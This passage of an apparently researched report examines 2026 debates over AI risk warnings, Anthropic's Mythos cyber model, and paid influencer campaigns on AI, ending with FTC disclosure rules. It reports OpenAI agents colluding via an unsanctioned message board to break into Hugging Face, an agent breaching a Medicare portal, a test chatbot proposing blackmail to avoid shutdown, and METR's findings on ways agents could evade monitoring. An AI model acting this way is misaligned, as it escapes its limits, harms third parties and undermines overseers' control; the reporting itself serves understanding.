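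Others in the field also thought that the danger was real and that Anthropic was using it as marketing. In The Star's *Mythos AI alarm bells* (2026), the security executive Alex Stamos acknowledged a real threat from hackers using agents and made fun of Anthropic's "marketing schtick". David Sacks, who advised the US president on technology, thought the world had to take Mythos seriously but complained of the company's "history of scare tactics". Willison was more sympathetic in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). A security blogger was much less so in flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, complaining that only seven of the 244 pages in Anthropic's main document on Mythos dealt with the claim that the model was too dangerous to release. Those pages had no baseline for comparison and never mentioned fuzzers,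 programs long used to find flaws automatically by feeding software unexpected input.

### What independent tests found

The AI Security Institute, a British government body, soon tested the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model averaged 16.

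The simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the researchers couldn't say whether it would succeed against a well-defended company. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that when the researchers tested a newer version in May, it completed the attack in six of ten attempts and also solved a simulation that the earlier version had failed to solve.

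Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) is the most direct attempt to answer that question. Epoch distinguished finding flaws from turning them into working attacks, and combined about fifteen tests, mostly of the latter. It estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

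The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. By June, Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). But the partners had up to $100 million in credits for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much money. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, had already used other AI tools before they tried Mythos. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. Epoch concluded that the model's abilities weren't just hype, though Anthropic had claimed a leap in both skills and the public evidence clearly supported only one.

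### What Anthropic stood to gain from Mythos

Anthropic could still make money from a model it wouldn't sell to the public. The $100 million was in credits for its own service, and it donated $4 million in cash. Once the credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) they put into the model and $125 per million it produced. Two of the partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, and their executives soon warned of a flood of new flaws and a catastrophic attack within the year. The heads of America's biggest banks met the treasury secretary and the chairman of the Federal Reserve to discuss the model. There were also rumours that Anthropic would list its shares, and it filed to go public in October.

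Sam Altman of OpenAI called Anthropic's Claude Mythos announcement "clearly incredible marketing" and compared it to threatening people with a bomb and then offering them a shelter for $100 million, according to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026). The comparison was slightly unfair because, at least at first, Anthropic was giving its partners the $100 million in credits. OpenAI, which had bought TBPN that month, was also finishing a similar model for a small group of companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026).

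The restriction cost Anthropic sales, but not for long. On June 9, nine weeks after the announcement, it released two more models from the same family, according to mythos.one. The public version, Fable 5, passed risky requests to a weaker model, while trusted partners could use Mythos 5 with fewer restrictions. Anthropic had said in April that it wanted to release models this capable once it had better safeguards, so the release followed its stated plan. Sceptics can still reasonably ask how severe the danger was if safeguards could contain it so quickly.

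### The argument that danger is marketing

Different critics make different parts of the argument. Together, the parts run roughly as follows:

1. *A dangerous ability is still an ability.* Naureckas (2026), in *The AI Mythos*, imagines a company that boasts of being able to destroy the world and then tells investors to "imagine what we can do for your hedge fund".
2. *The company controls the evidence.* The linguist Emily Bender complains of "unsubstantiated claims of power", in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).
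3. *Frightening stories spread for free.* Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) calls such stories "the best advertising money can't buy". Its example is OpenAI's account of a test of GPT-4, which omitted the prompts and help that people had given the model.
4. *Fear gives the company political influence.* The philosopher Shannon Vallor argues that if people see AI as almost supernaturally dangerous, they feel powerless and think that only the companies can protect them.
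5. *So the company gains by warning people whether or not the danger is real*, and the public should discount what it says.

Most of the critics' argument is plausible, but they disagree about what the companies want from regulators. LeCun thinks the companies want regulation that would cripple their rivals, while others think the companies want to be left alone. Different companies could want different things, but a theory is hard to test if both outcomes would confirm it.

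A warning that serves a company's interests may be weak evidence and still be true, as with a security vendor's announcement of a crisis. Critics who say Anthropic exaggerated still need evidence about the model, such as the curl result, because the company's motives alone don't show that it did.

Companies' warnings can also be used against them in court. In November 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued five AI companies to block further development of the most advanced models. The suit cites company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The companies may have judged that the publicity was worth this legal risk, but ordinary advertisements rarely carry it.

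Many of the people who warn about AI have no model to sell. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, left Google in 2023 mainly so he could criticise it freely. Fortune reported that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio called for urgent international cooperation over Mythos. Some people who warn about AI depend on foundations or campaign groups with their own interests, but those groups gain nothing when Anthropic signs up a customer.

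*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) considered the broader claim that talk of human extinction increases hype and investment. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the paper found no evidence that talk of extinction had caused this. It considered ChatGPT a simpler explanation for both the money and the worry. It also noted that tobacco and energy executives usually played risks down.

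One of the authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on these risks. A lack of evidence that the talk attracted investment also isn't evidence that it didn't. The larger problem is that their argument is about the whole industry, while the Mythos announcement was about one company's product. An investor can't learn which shares to buy from hearing that AI might end the world, but can from hearing that Anthropic has the best hacking model. So their reply answers the general charge better than the charge about Mythos. They also doubted that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, a claim that experiments can test more directly.

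### Two tests in July 2026

Mythos Preview soon produced a result that outside experts could check. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on July 28, 2026, Anthropic reported that the model and one researcher had found an attack on HAWK, a method for making digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a program. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. The attack effectively halved HAWK's key strength. Finding it took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs.

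HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). Because they had good reason to defend their own work, this is stronger evidence of the model's ability than anything Anthropic published in April. But their decision doesn't answer Schneier and Lie's question about false alarms, because one success can't show how often the model fails.

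The other test was the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the evaluation was scored, whereas TBPN's host had supposed they were trying to steal the answers.

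The marketing argument doesn't explain this incident well. OpenAI admitted responsibility only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. In November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The attack would also be a strange way to advertise, since customers want agents that stay within the limits set for them, even if 700 agents working together could make the technology look powerful.

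The break-in also bears on the argument over the spying report. Researchers in the DeepLearning.AI article had said that agents couldn't yet carry out tasks with many steps without human input. They may have been right about the models of 2025, but by July 2026 agents clearly could. The behaviour of OpenAI's agents doesn't show whether Anthropic's 80–90% figure was accurate, though.

### The incentive to keep quiet

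Companies have more reason to keep quiet about weak safeguards and disobedient agents than about a model's skill at hacking, which can impress customers. Strauss and colleagues found that AI companies' occasional disclosures about risk dealt almost entirely with malicious use by other people. The spying report and the Mythos announcement both fit this pattern.

METR's reviews of Anthropic in late 2026 are unusual because METR saw material that the company kept from the public. *Review of the ‘Misalignment in high-stakes settings’ section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in October, assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by acting against people's wishes. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It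 called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

Anthropic left some examples out of the public version of the report. Those examples led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so anyone who read only the public version would have had too much confidence in the monitoring.

In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Using internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers speed up. METR also said the company's August risk report had understated the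 acceleration.

Anthropic's explanation for the redactions is plausible, because faster progress elsewhere could make AI more dangerous. But the redactions also protect Anthropic from its competitors, and readers can't tell which reason mattered more. Anthropic deserves credit for showing METR the evidence and allowing it to publish unflattering conclusions. None of the security vendors whose surveys spread widely is known to have invited a comparable review.

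Secrecy can also delay a warning to the people affected. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government didn't learn of it until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). How badly OpenAI behaved depends partly on when it discovered the breach. By mid-October the company had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Most dated from May or June, so the public typically heard about them months later.

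Employees can sometimes tell outsiders what a company hasn't published, at some risk to themselves. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

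The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

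Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a real rule, and their colleagues may still have concluded that it was safer to say less. Outsiders can't tell whether the researchers broke a rule without seeing the messages and the policy. OpenAI hadn't cut METR off. On October 22, METR published *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), in which two researchers with deep access to the company's systems described several ways an agent could avoid monitoring. They also found that when their tests began, OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to every such run for its most capable models.

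## Creators paid to promote AI, to oppose regulation or to warn of catastrophe

In 2025 and 2026, companies paid creators to promote AI products, political groups paid them to promote the industry's views, and non-profits paid them to warn that AI could kill everyone. Readers know whose report it is when Anthropic publishes one about its own model, but a creator's post is harder to judge because the creator speaks in a personal voice and the payer may be named only in a small label or not at all.

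### Deals to promote AI products

CNBC reported in February 2026 that Google and Microsoft were paying creators $400,000 to $600,000 for long deals. The key passage, which Aftermath quotes, relies on one unnamed person familiar with the deals. The figure is plausible, but nobody outside the deals can check it because the terms are private.

Shibu adds that AI brands pay up to $100,000 for a single post in shorter campaigns, and that some creators also get travel, event invitations and early access to tools. AJ Eckstein, who runs Creator Match, an agency that connects brands with creators, told CNBC that some of the bigger companies have so much money that they don't bother to negotiate. An agency like his presumably benefits if creators and brands believe this.

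Technical creators earn less. Megan Lieu, a data scientist with about 400,000 followers, said her campaigns usually pay between $5,000 and $30,000, according to MEXC's *Even $500,000 can’t win over social media influencers*, a repost of an article about the CNBC report. She has promoted Anthropic's Claude Code on LinkedIn but didn't disclose how much AI companies had paid her. A $30,000 campaign would cost $75 per thousand of her followers, about three times what Ben's Bites charges per thousand subscribers for its top slot. But a campaign may include several posts, and not every follower sees them.

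Lieu's posts probably matter more for agent risk than the biggest deals do, because many of her followers are likely to write software or work with data. A coding agent can read and change a programmer's files and run commands, so a careless setup may expose passwords or company systems. Her LinkedIn post offered Claude Code as a way to "take your programming to the next level" with agentic AI. She doesn't mention permissions or prompt injection in the quoted sentence.

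One sentence can't show what the rest of the post said, and no published study appears to have counted how often sponsored posts about agents mention their risks. But the format gives creators little reason to mention them. Companies like working with creators because they can show a concrete use, such as debugging a program with an AI assistant. If the agent deleted the wrong folder during filming, most creators would probably film the demonstration again and leave out the mistake.

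Anthropic has some reason to want a warning in these posts, because a customer whose agent destroys a week's work may cancel. A creator could explain in half a minute which folders to keep away from the agent and which actions should need approval. A sponsor could require this in the contract, but it is unknown whether any sponsor does.

OpenAI has also paid for trips, including a retreat for creators in the summer of 2026 with ChatGPT workshops, beekeeping and farm-to-table dinners (Sataua, 2026, *OpenAI wanted a feel-good influencer trip. It created a ‘comms disaster’ instead*). The guests included people who post about business and job interviews, and OpenAI invited them to test and promote a new tool for work, according to Straight Arrow News' *OpenAI influencer retreat sparks debate over AI, sponsorships and ‘selling out’*. Followers and other creators criticised the guests, and much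 of the argument was about selling out. Even so, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is paying influencers to convince you to use ChatGPT* reported in September that the company was increasing its use of influencers.

OpenAI told CNBC that it gives creators early access and "the freedom to show us what's creatively possible with AI". That is a reasonable defence against the charge that it writes their scripts, but a company can influence coverage without writing scripts by choosing whom to invite. Jack Lepiarz, a performer with more than 7 million followers, rejects every AI deal because he thinks the technology will make it harder for people to earn a living. When creators like him refuse, those who accept are on average more enthusiastic about AI, as happens with industrial selection in research.

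### Build American AI

Some campaigns promote a policy instead of a product. Build American AI is a non-profit linked to a super PAC, a fund that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections. Executives at OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz finance the super PAC, WIRED reported in May 2026 (Lorenz, *A Dark-Money Campaign Is Paying Influencers*).

"Dark money" means political spending by groups that don't disclose their donors. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), which argues for stricter rules on such spending, found that AI companies and their leaders had given more than $180 million to industry-affiliated super PACs and dark-money groups ahead of the midterm elections. The donors included OpenAI and Anthropic. It is unclear how much of the money reached creators.

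IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* summarises WIRED's findings. At first, creators praised American AI in ordinary lifestyle posts, such as family routines and productivity tips. Later, the campaign encouraged them to warn that China's progress threatened American jobs, data privacy and national security. Marketing agencies offered thousands of dollars per video and suggested scripts in which a creator might explain why the United States must stay ahead while cooking or looking after children. Some early posts carried an advertising label, but viewers couldn't always tell who had funded them.

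The campaign's videos emphasise the threat from Chinese AI and play down the risks of American AI, which they present as a help with daily life. Chinese AI may well raise real concerns about privacy and security, but a malicious email can hijack an agent whichever country its model comes from. A viewer who learned about AI risk only from these videos would therefore worry about where an agent was made and overlook what it was allowed to do.

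People who support rapid American development reply that the competition with China is real and that the United States needs to invest heavily to stay ahead. This is a serious position that many people hold without being paid, and its supporters could also argue for it in advertisements that name the payer. Some creators declined the work because they were uncomfortable with the focus on China and putting political messages into lifestyle videos.

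### Tracing the Urban Legend campaigns

On November 16, 2026, Model Republic published a much larger investigation by Philip Dowdell, *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* Dowdell concluded that more than 80 influencers on X had "likely been paid" to share a series of mostly pro-industry articles for over a year. At least two dozen campaigns, each promoting a different web page, concerned AI and appeared to run through Urban Legend, an influencer marketing company.

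Dowdell found them by following links. Clicking a shortened link in one of the posts sent the browser first to an address at mycreator.studio, which contained a code for the creator and the campaign, and then almost instantly to the article. Websites often count clicks, but a third party was counting these. Dowdell found more than 8,000 posts with links that passed through the same address, most of them for campaigns unrelated to AI.

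Evidence from links connected mycreator.studio to Urban Legend. WIRED had identified another web domain that the company used in 2022, and links from that domain had passed through mycreator.studio as early as 2021. Many of the newer links also led to pages whose addresses listed "urban_legend" as the source of the visit, and none listed only other sources.

Many of the posts very likely earned money, but the evidence of payment is less direct and doesn't show that any particular post did. An archived copy of Urban Legend's software from December 2023 contained terms promising creators fees for "conversions" such as clicks and sign-ups. One influencer, who had shared more than a hundred of the tracked links, publicly invited others to become paid influencers through the company.

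Dowdell's investigation provides the least information about who hired Urban Legend. One post, labelled as an advertisement, mentioned Build American AI. Several campaigns promoted articles by Jordan Schachtel, an adviser at Innovation Council Action, a dark-money group linked to David Sacks. Others helped Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI companies use, by promoting its chip sales to China or an interview with its former chief executive, Jensen Huang. A company can benefit from a campaign without paying for it, and the article's title reasonably leaves open who hired the firm. Urban Legend declined to comment.

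Some of the promoted articles may also have been paid for. Trending Politics, a news site, had filed four of its five articles in these campaigns under "Sponsored" or "Sponsored Plus". Upward News, which sells articles as advertising, ran an unsigned piece praising the sale of Nvidia chips to China. Urban Legend's first link to that piece appeared within two and a half hours of its publication. Both the apparent personal recommendation and the apparent news report it linked to could therefore have been advertisements.

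Most of the campaigns attacked OpenAI and Anthropic as "woke" or repeated the Trump administration's position on China and chips. Others opposed regulation or mocked "AI doomers". Only three of the promoted articles, at most one in eight, were cautionary or favoured AI safety.

The campaigns are too inconsistent to look like one industry's plan. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has ties to Build American AI, yet the same network of influencers attacked OpenAI. Build American AI warned people about Chinese AI, while other campaigns welcomed selling China the chips to build it. Model Republic notes that Urban Legend works for many clients, whose aims sometimes conflict. The simplest explanation is that the company sells access to its influencers to almost anyone, and that most of the buyers interested in AI opposed regulation.

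The Midas Project, which publishes Model Republic, criticises AI companies, so it had a reason to look for this story and to give it an unflattering headline. It also benefits from creator funding. A journalist in the second group of fellows at the Frame Fellowship, a programme for creators who cover AI safety, was due to make videos with The Midas Project, according to *Meet the Fellows*, a post announcing the group. But Model Republic published the data behind its investigation, and anyone can follow the links to check the redirects, so the publisher's motives matter more for its guesses about who paid.

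Some of the press coverage was less careful. In TechRadar's *Influencers were paid to back Donald Trump's Nvidia AI chip export*, Udinmwen (2026) reported a likely payment as definite. The page's summary also said that all 80 or more influencers had promoted chip exports to China, although only some of the campaigns were about that. It put their reach at 14 million followers, a figure that probably counts some people several times and doesn't show how many saw a post.

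### Non-profits that pay for warnings

The organisations that warn of catastrophe have adopted similar methods. The videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British non-profit, drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026. ControlAI got 1.6 million views from one paid collaboration with a YouTuber and 1.8 million from sponsoring an episode of Hank Green's science show SciShow. One video from its work with creators was called "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". The viewing figures come from The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, published in April 2026, which doesn't give the fees.

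Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, defends the payments by saying that there is a "massive awareness gap" and that creators are now one of the main ways people get information. Green defends them too, though he isn't convinced by the message. He leans towards thinking that "it's silly to think AI would kill us", but wants his viewers to hear a range of opinions. He has also interviewed critics of AI hype without a sponsor, which is evidence of his good faith. Still, the warning received 1.8 million views on a trusted show whose host has doubts about it.

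The Future of Life Institute funds creators through an accelerator, which had supported 30 projects by April and planned to spend $100,000 a month. A year at that rate would pay for two of the largest deals that Google and Microsoft reportedly offered. *Digital Media Accelerator*, the programme's application page, accuses AI companies of "recklessly racing unchecked" and invites proposals for explainer videos, daily news accounts, newsletters and podcasts. In September 2026 the institute gave priority to content on companies' race to replace people, harmful incidents, and the loss of control over advanced systems.

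The institute requires creators to disclose its support in a way that suits their platform, which is a better policy than Urban Legend's influencers seem to have followed. The page lists no requirement that applicants reach particular conclusions, but someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated would have little reason to apply. The institute prefers creators who will keep covering the subject regularly, so a creator who hopes for more funding also has a reason not to change their mind.

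The Frame Fellowship trains creators in person. The first programme ran for eight weeks from January 2026 in San Francisco and covered flights, housing, meals and a stipend, according to the listing *The Frame Fellowship*. During the programme, fellows had to devote 60% of their content to AI's effects on society. They did not have to take a particular view, and videos about automation at work counted as well as videos about extinction. One fellow, Janet Oganah, mostly discusses AI and jobs for an audience that is about 70% women.

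Akshyae Singh, who founded the fellowship with Austin Chen, described its results in *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety* (Singh, 2026). Eleven fellows made more than 260 pieces of content, which Singh estimates received over 7 million views, or about 27,000 per piece. Afterwards, about seven of the fellows (60%) received funding or contracts from organisations including the Future of Life Institute and ControlAI. ControlAI was also one of the fellowship's partners, according to a fellow's funding appeal on Manifund, a charitable funding site, so fellows could see early on who might later sponsor them.

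Singh presents the fellowship as education, but the plans for the second group sound more like public relations. Singh offered AI safety organisations an "Amplifier" track that would place fellows inside them to "amplify your messages". Many of the 14 people chosen for the autumn were to work with such organisations, including the Center for AI Safety. Several had been journalists at outlets such as CNN and the BBC. Viewers who recognise a former correspondent may expect independent reporting, so it matters whether the videos name the host organisation. Singh's account of the first programme doesn't mention a disclosure rule.

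Campaigns also pay ordinary people with small followings. *An Army of Paid Creators Is Carpeting the Web With Political Content* (Bensinger and Thompson, 2026), published in The New York Times, reported that a progressive group had paid more than 100 creators up to $30 a post for videos about the cost of living. One creator pretended to be a struggling young man in Texas. The article also described similar campaigns on other subjects, including one that paid people to call for tighter regulation of AI. So hidden persuasion isn't confined to the industry's side, although one campaign doesn't show how common it is among supporters of regulation.

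### "Blackmail" becomes "murder"

Drew Spartz runs Species, a YouTube channel about AI safety with more than 300,000 subscribers. He made a video about a test by Anthropic in which a chatbot raised the possibility of blackmailing people to stop them from switching it off. Few people watched the video at first. Spartz then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", and the video later reached 10 million views. He told the story to other creators at a Frame Fellowship event in Berkeley, as an example of how to find an audience for research.

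Spartz took "murder" from a detail in Anthropic's paper that the researchers hadn't emphasised, and that detail became the main thing that millions of people learned about the experiment. Many people who saw only the title wouldn't have known that the behaviour came from a test. The change of title may not explain all of the new views, since YouTube sometimes starts recommending an old video for other reasons. Creators who heard the story would still have concluded that alarming titles attract more views.

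Nobody is reported to have paid Spartz to change the title. YouTube pays creators according to their audience, so he had a reason to choose the more frightening word whatever his funders wanted. That incentive affects every creator in this section. It may be stronger for people who warn about AI, because a title containing "murder" or a newspaper headline about rogue agents attracts more attention than a video about sensible permissions.

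### What a viewer's attention costs

AI safety funders have tried to work out which creators give them the most for their money. In September 2025, Chen and Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, proposed the "quality-adjusted viewer-minute":

views × video length × share watched × audience quality × fidelity × alignment

The first three terms give the total watch time. *Audience quality* is 1 for an average person and higher for influential viewers. *Fidelity* measures how well the video conveys an important message, compared with an average video by Robert Miles, an early AI safety YouTuber. *Alignment* runs from −1 to 1, where 1 is the message the funder most wants to spread and −1 is its opposite.

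Chen and Abramovitch say openly that the last term depends on the funder's values. If a funder used it to choose projects, a careful video that reached the opposite conclusion to the funder's would have a negative value, however accurate it was. Other payers, such as marketing departments at AI companies, presumably make similar judgements but usually don't publish them.

Chen and Abramovitch found that good channels produced 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar, compared with about 8 ordinary viewer-minutes from paying YouTube to promote a video. The apparent advantage of 19 to 37 times is misleading because only the channels' minutes are adjusted for quality. Miles's videos had cost an estimated $1 million and produced about 31.6 million viewer-minutes, or 32 per dollar, which is about four times the advertising figure. Multiplying by the score of 12 that Chen and Abramovitch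 gave his audience raises his result to about 380.

The underlying data had problems too. One creator objected that the estimate for his short videos should have been 389 adjusted minutes per dollar, not 18, because Chen and Abramovitch had overstated his budget and greatly understated his viewing time. He also pointed out that they had credited the Future of Life Institute's podcast with the 17 million views of the institute's whole channel, when the podcast had about 1 million. He added that some other podcasts had bought part of their audience through advertising. *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that viewer-minutes were the wrong measure if the aim was to get people to act.

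Chen also has an interest in the answer because he later co-founded the Frame Fellowship. The article disclosed that Manifund, where he works, might run a programme for creators. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators*, an early pitch for such a programme, then promised about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar and called this "attention arbitrage". The errors came to light because Chen and Abramovitch, to their credit, published their spreadsheet and invited corrections.

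Singh also proposed a cheaper scheme on Manifund, in which $55,000 would pay for about 275 videos by 100 creators, or $200 a video. Singh projected 11 to 14 million views, at $3.90 to $5 per thousand. The top slot in Ben's Bites costs over ten times as much, at about $63 per thousand opened emails. An opened email and a glance at a short video aren't equivalent, but the gap suggests that campaigns for the public and campaigns for practitioners use different channels because advertisers will pay more to reach people who may buy their software.

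### The campaigns compared

| | Product promotion | Industry-aligned politics | Safety groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payer | Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, OpenAI | Build American AI; mostly unknown for Urban Legend's campaigns | ControlAI, Future of Life Institute, Frame Fellowship |
| Fee | $5,000 to $600,000 a campaign | Thousands of dollars a video, or payment per click or sign-up | $100,000 a month planned by the institute; stipend and living costs from Frame |
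| Instructions | Usually show the product in use | Suggested scripts, or articles to share | Preferred topics; 60% of content on AI's social effects at Frame |
| Disclosure | Not reported for most deals | Some labels without a clear funder; none on most Urban Legend posts | Required by the institute; SciShow episode was a paid post |
| Reach | About 400,000 followers for Lieu | More than 80 accounts on X | 1.6 and 1.8 million views for two ControlAI videos; 7 million for Frame |
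| Message about risk | None in the quoted Claude Code line | Danger comes from China or from regulation | People may lose control of AI or die |

On the available evidence, the safety groups were more open than the political campaigns about who paid, but they also made some of the most extreme claims. Whether a video discloses its funding is a separate question from whether it is accurate. American law requires creators to disclose payment for promoting a product but mostly not for promoting a political opinion, which may explain some of the difference between Lieu's kind of work and Urban Legend's. Many creators seem willing not to disclose payment. In NewsGuard's *Pay to Say* (2026), a sting operation, 35% of TikTok influencers agreed to promote election candidates without disclosing that they would be paid.

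Industry figures have criticized the safety groups' motives and the effects of their language. Sacks blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home, Chris Lehane of OpenAI blamed the rhetoric of "doomers". The alleged attacker seems to have written about a book on AI extinction. The attack is a good reason to be careful with titles like Spartz's, though it doesn't show that the book's argument is false.

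Critics also say that the regulation the AI safety movement wants would favour Anthropic, in which two of the movement's most influential donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, invested early. Moskovitz's foundation, then called Open Philanthropy, was the largest funder that Chen and Abramovitch listed for Rational Animations, an animated YouTube channel about AI safety and related subjects. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, denies that safety advocates raise the alarm to help AI companies. He worries instead that too many advocates are close to the companies and reluctant to propose anything that would really hurt those companies.

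Merve Hickok, who runs the non-profit Center for AI & Digital Policy, criticises both camps. Hickok thinks the money behind them has polarised the field and drawn attention away from AI's effects on civil rights, which need more of it.

Funding doesn't fully explain the warnings. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported in September that Jacob Coxon's resignation post had drawn over 110 million views on X. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, then publicly put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. No sponsor is known to have paid for Coxon's post, which had about 60 times as many views as the SciShow episode. X counts views more generously than YouTube, but the gap is so large that one insider's warning may well have reached more people than all of Frame's videos.

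### The public and practitioners

Most of these campaigns targeted people who will never configure an agent. Build American AI used lifestyle creators, Urban Legend's influencers mostly wrote for supporters of Donald Trump, and ControlAI sponsored a general science show. The funders wanted to persuade voters to favour or oppose regulation, and a campaign can do that without changing any company's security settings.

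Product promotion is the main exception. OpenAI's retreat for business creators and Lieu's posts about Claude Code were meant to get people to use particular tools at work. These campaigns are therefore the most likely to affect how people set up agents, and they also contain the least information about risk.

A few safety creators also reach technical audiences. Frame's fellows have included a software engineer leaving Oracle to make technical explainers and a former AI product manager who turns research papers into videos. Veronica Hylak, a fellow in the first group, made a video called "AI Just Retaliated Against a Developer", which would interest people who run coding agents. Developers also watch SciShow, and a director alarmed by a video called "murder" may ask the security team about it. The public campaigns could therefore reach practitioners indirectly, but it is hard to say whether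 they would lead to tighter permissions or only to a discussion.

The little evidence on practitioners is anecdotal. When Abramovitch asked people in AI safety which communicators they thought of, nearly all of them mentioned Miles first, and a few said his videos were part of the reason for their careers. But Abramovitch asked only people already working in AI safety, so the answers leave out viewers who watched the same videos and didn't join the field.

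None of the other measures shows what a developer did after watching. Urban Legend's system counts clicks and sign-ups, Singh counts views and followers, and the published accounts of Lieu's work give only her fees and audience size. Experiments, however, can test whether messages like these change what people believe.

AI companies could find out more easily than anyone else whether sponsored posts affect how much access people give their agents. If a creator's link carries a tracking code, the company may be able to tell which customers came from a sponsored post and compare the access they give their agents with the access other new customers give. Anthropic could also ask half of its sponsored creators to spend thirty seconds on permissions, then check whether their followers choose safer settings than the other creators' followers. If any company has run such a test, it hasn't published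 the results.

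## What disclosure rules require and what disclosure does to readers

Creators have to tell American viewers when they are paid to recommend a coding agent, but usually not when they are paid to recommend a policy on AI. Even when the law requires a label, experiments suggest that most readers overlook it.

### The American rules on endorsements

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices misleading advertising in the United States. Its *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) are an interpretation of the law, so a company that departs from them hasn't automatically broken the law. The agency still has to show that a particular advertisement was deceptive.

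An endorsement is a promotional message that people are likely to take as the opinion or experience of someone other than the advertiser. It doesn't have to include praise. In one of the FTC's examples, a developer pays a student to play its new game on a livestream, and the student endorses the game just by appearing to enjoy it. A data scientist paid by an AI company to demonstrate its coding agent would presumably be endorsing the agent in the same way.

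A material connection is a tie to the seller that might affect how much weight the audience gives an endorsement. Endorsers must disclose it if a "significant minority" of the audience doesn't know about it or expect it. Material connections can include money, free products, family and business relationships, early access to a product and even the possibility of being paid later. OpenAI's offer of early access to creators is therefore a material connection if they then recommend its products. FTC staff advise bloggers to disclose free travel and hotels even if they receive nothing else, so creators who promoted OpenAI's new tool after its summer retreat should have mentioned the trip. A creator with a deal to promote one company must also disclose it when criticising a competitor.

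Disclosures must be "clear and conspicuous", which means difficult to miss and easy to understand. On social media they should be unavoidable, so a note on the creator's profile page is not enough, and neither is one that appears only after the viewer clicks "more". If a video's pitch uses both sound and pictures, the disclosure should too. A platform's built-in label may be too small or too brief to meet the standard.

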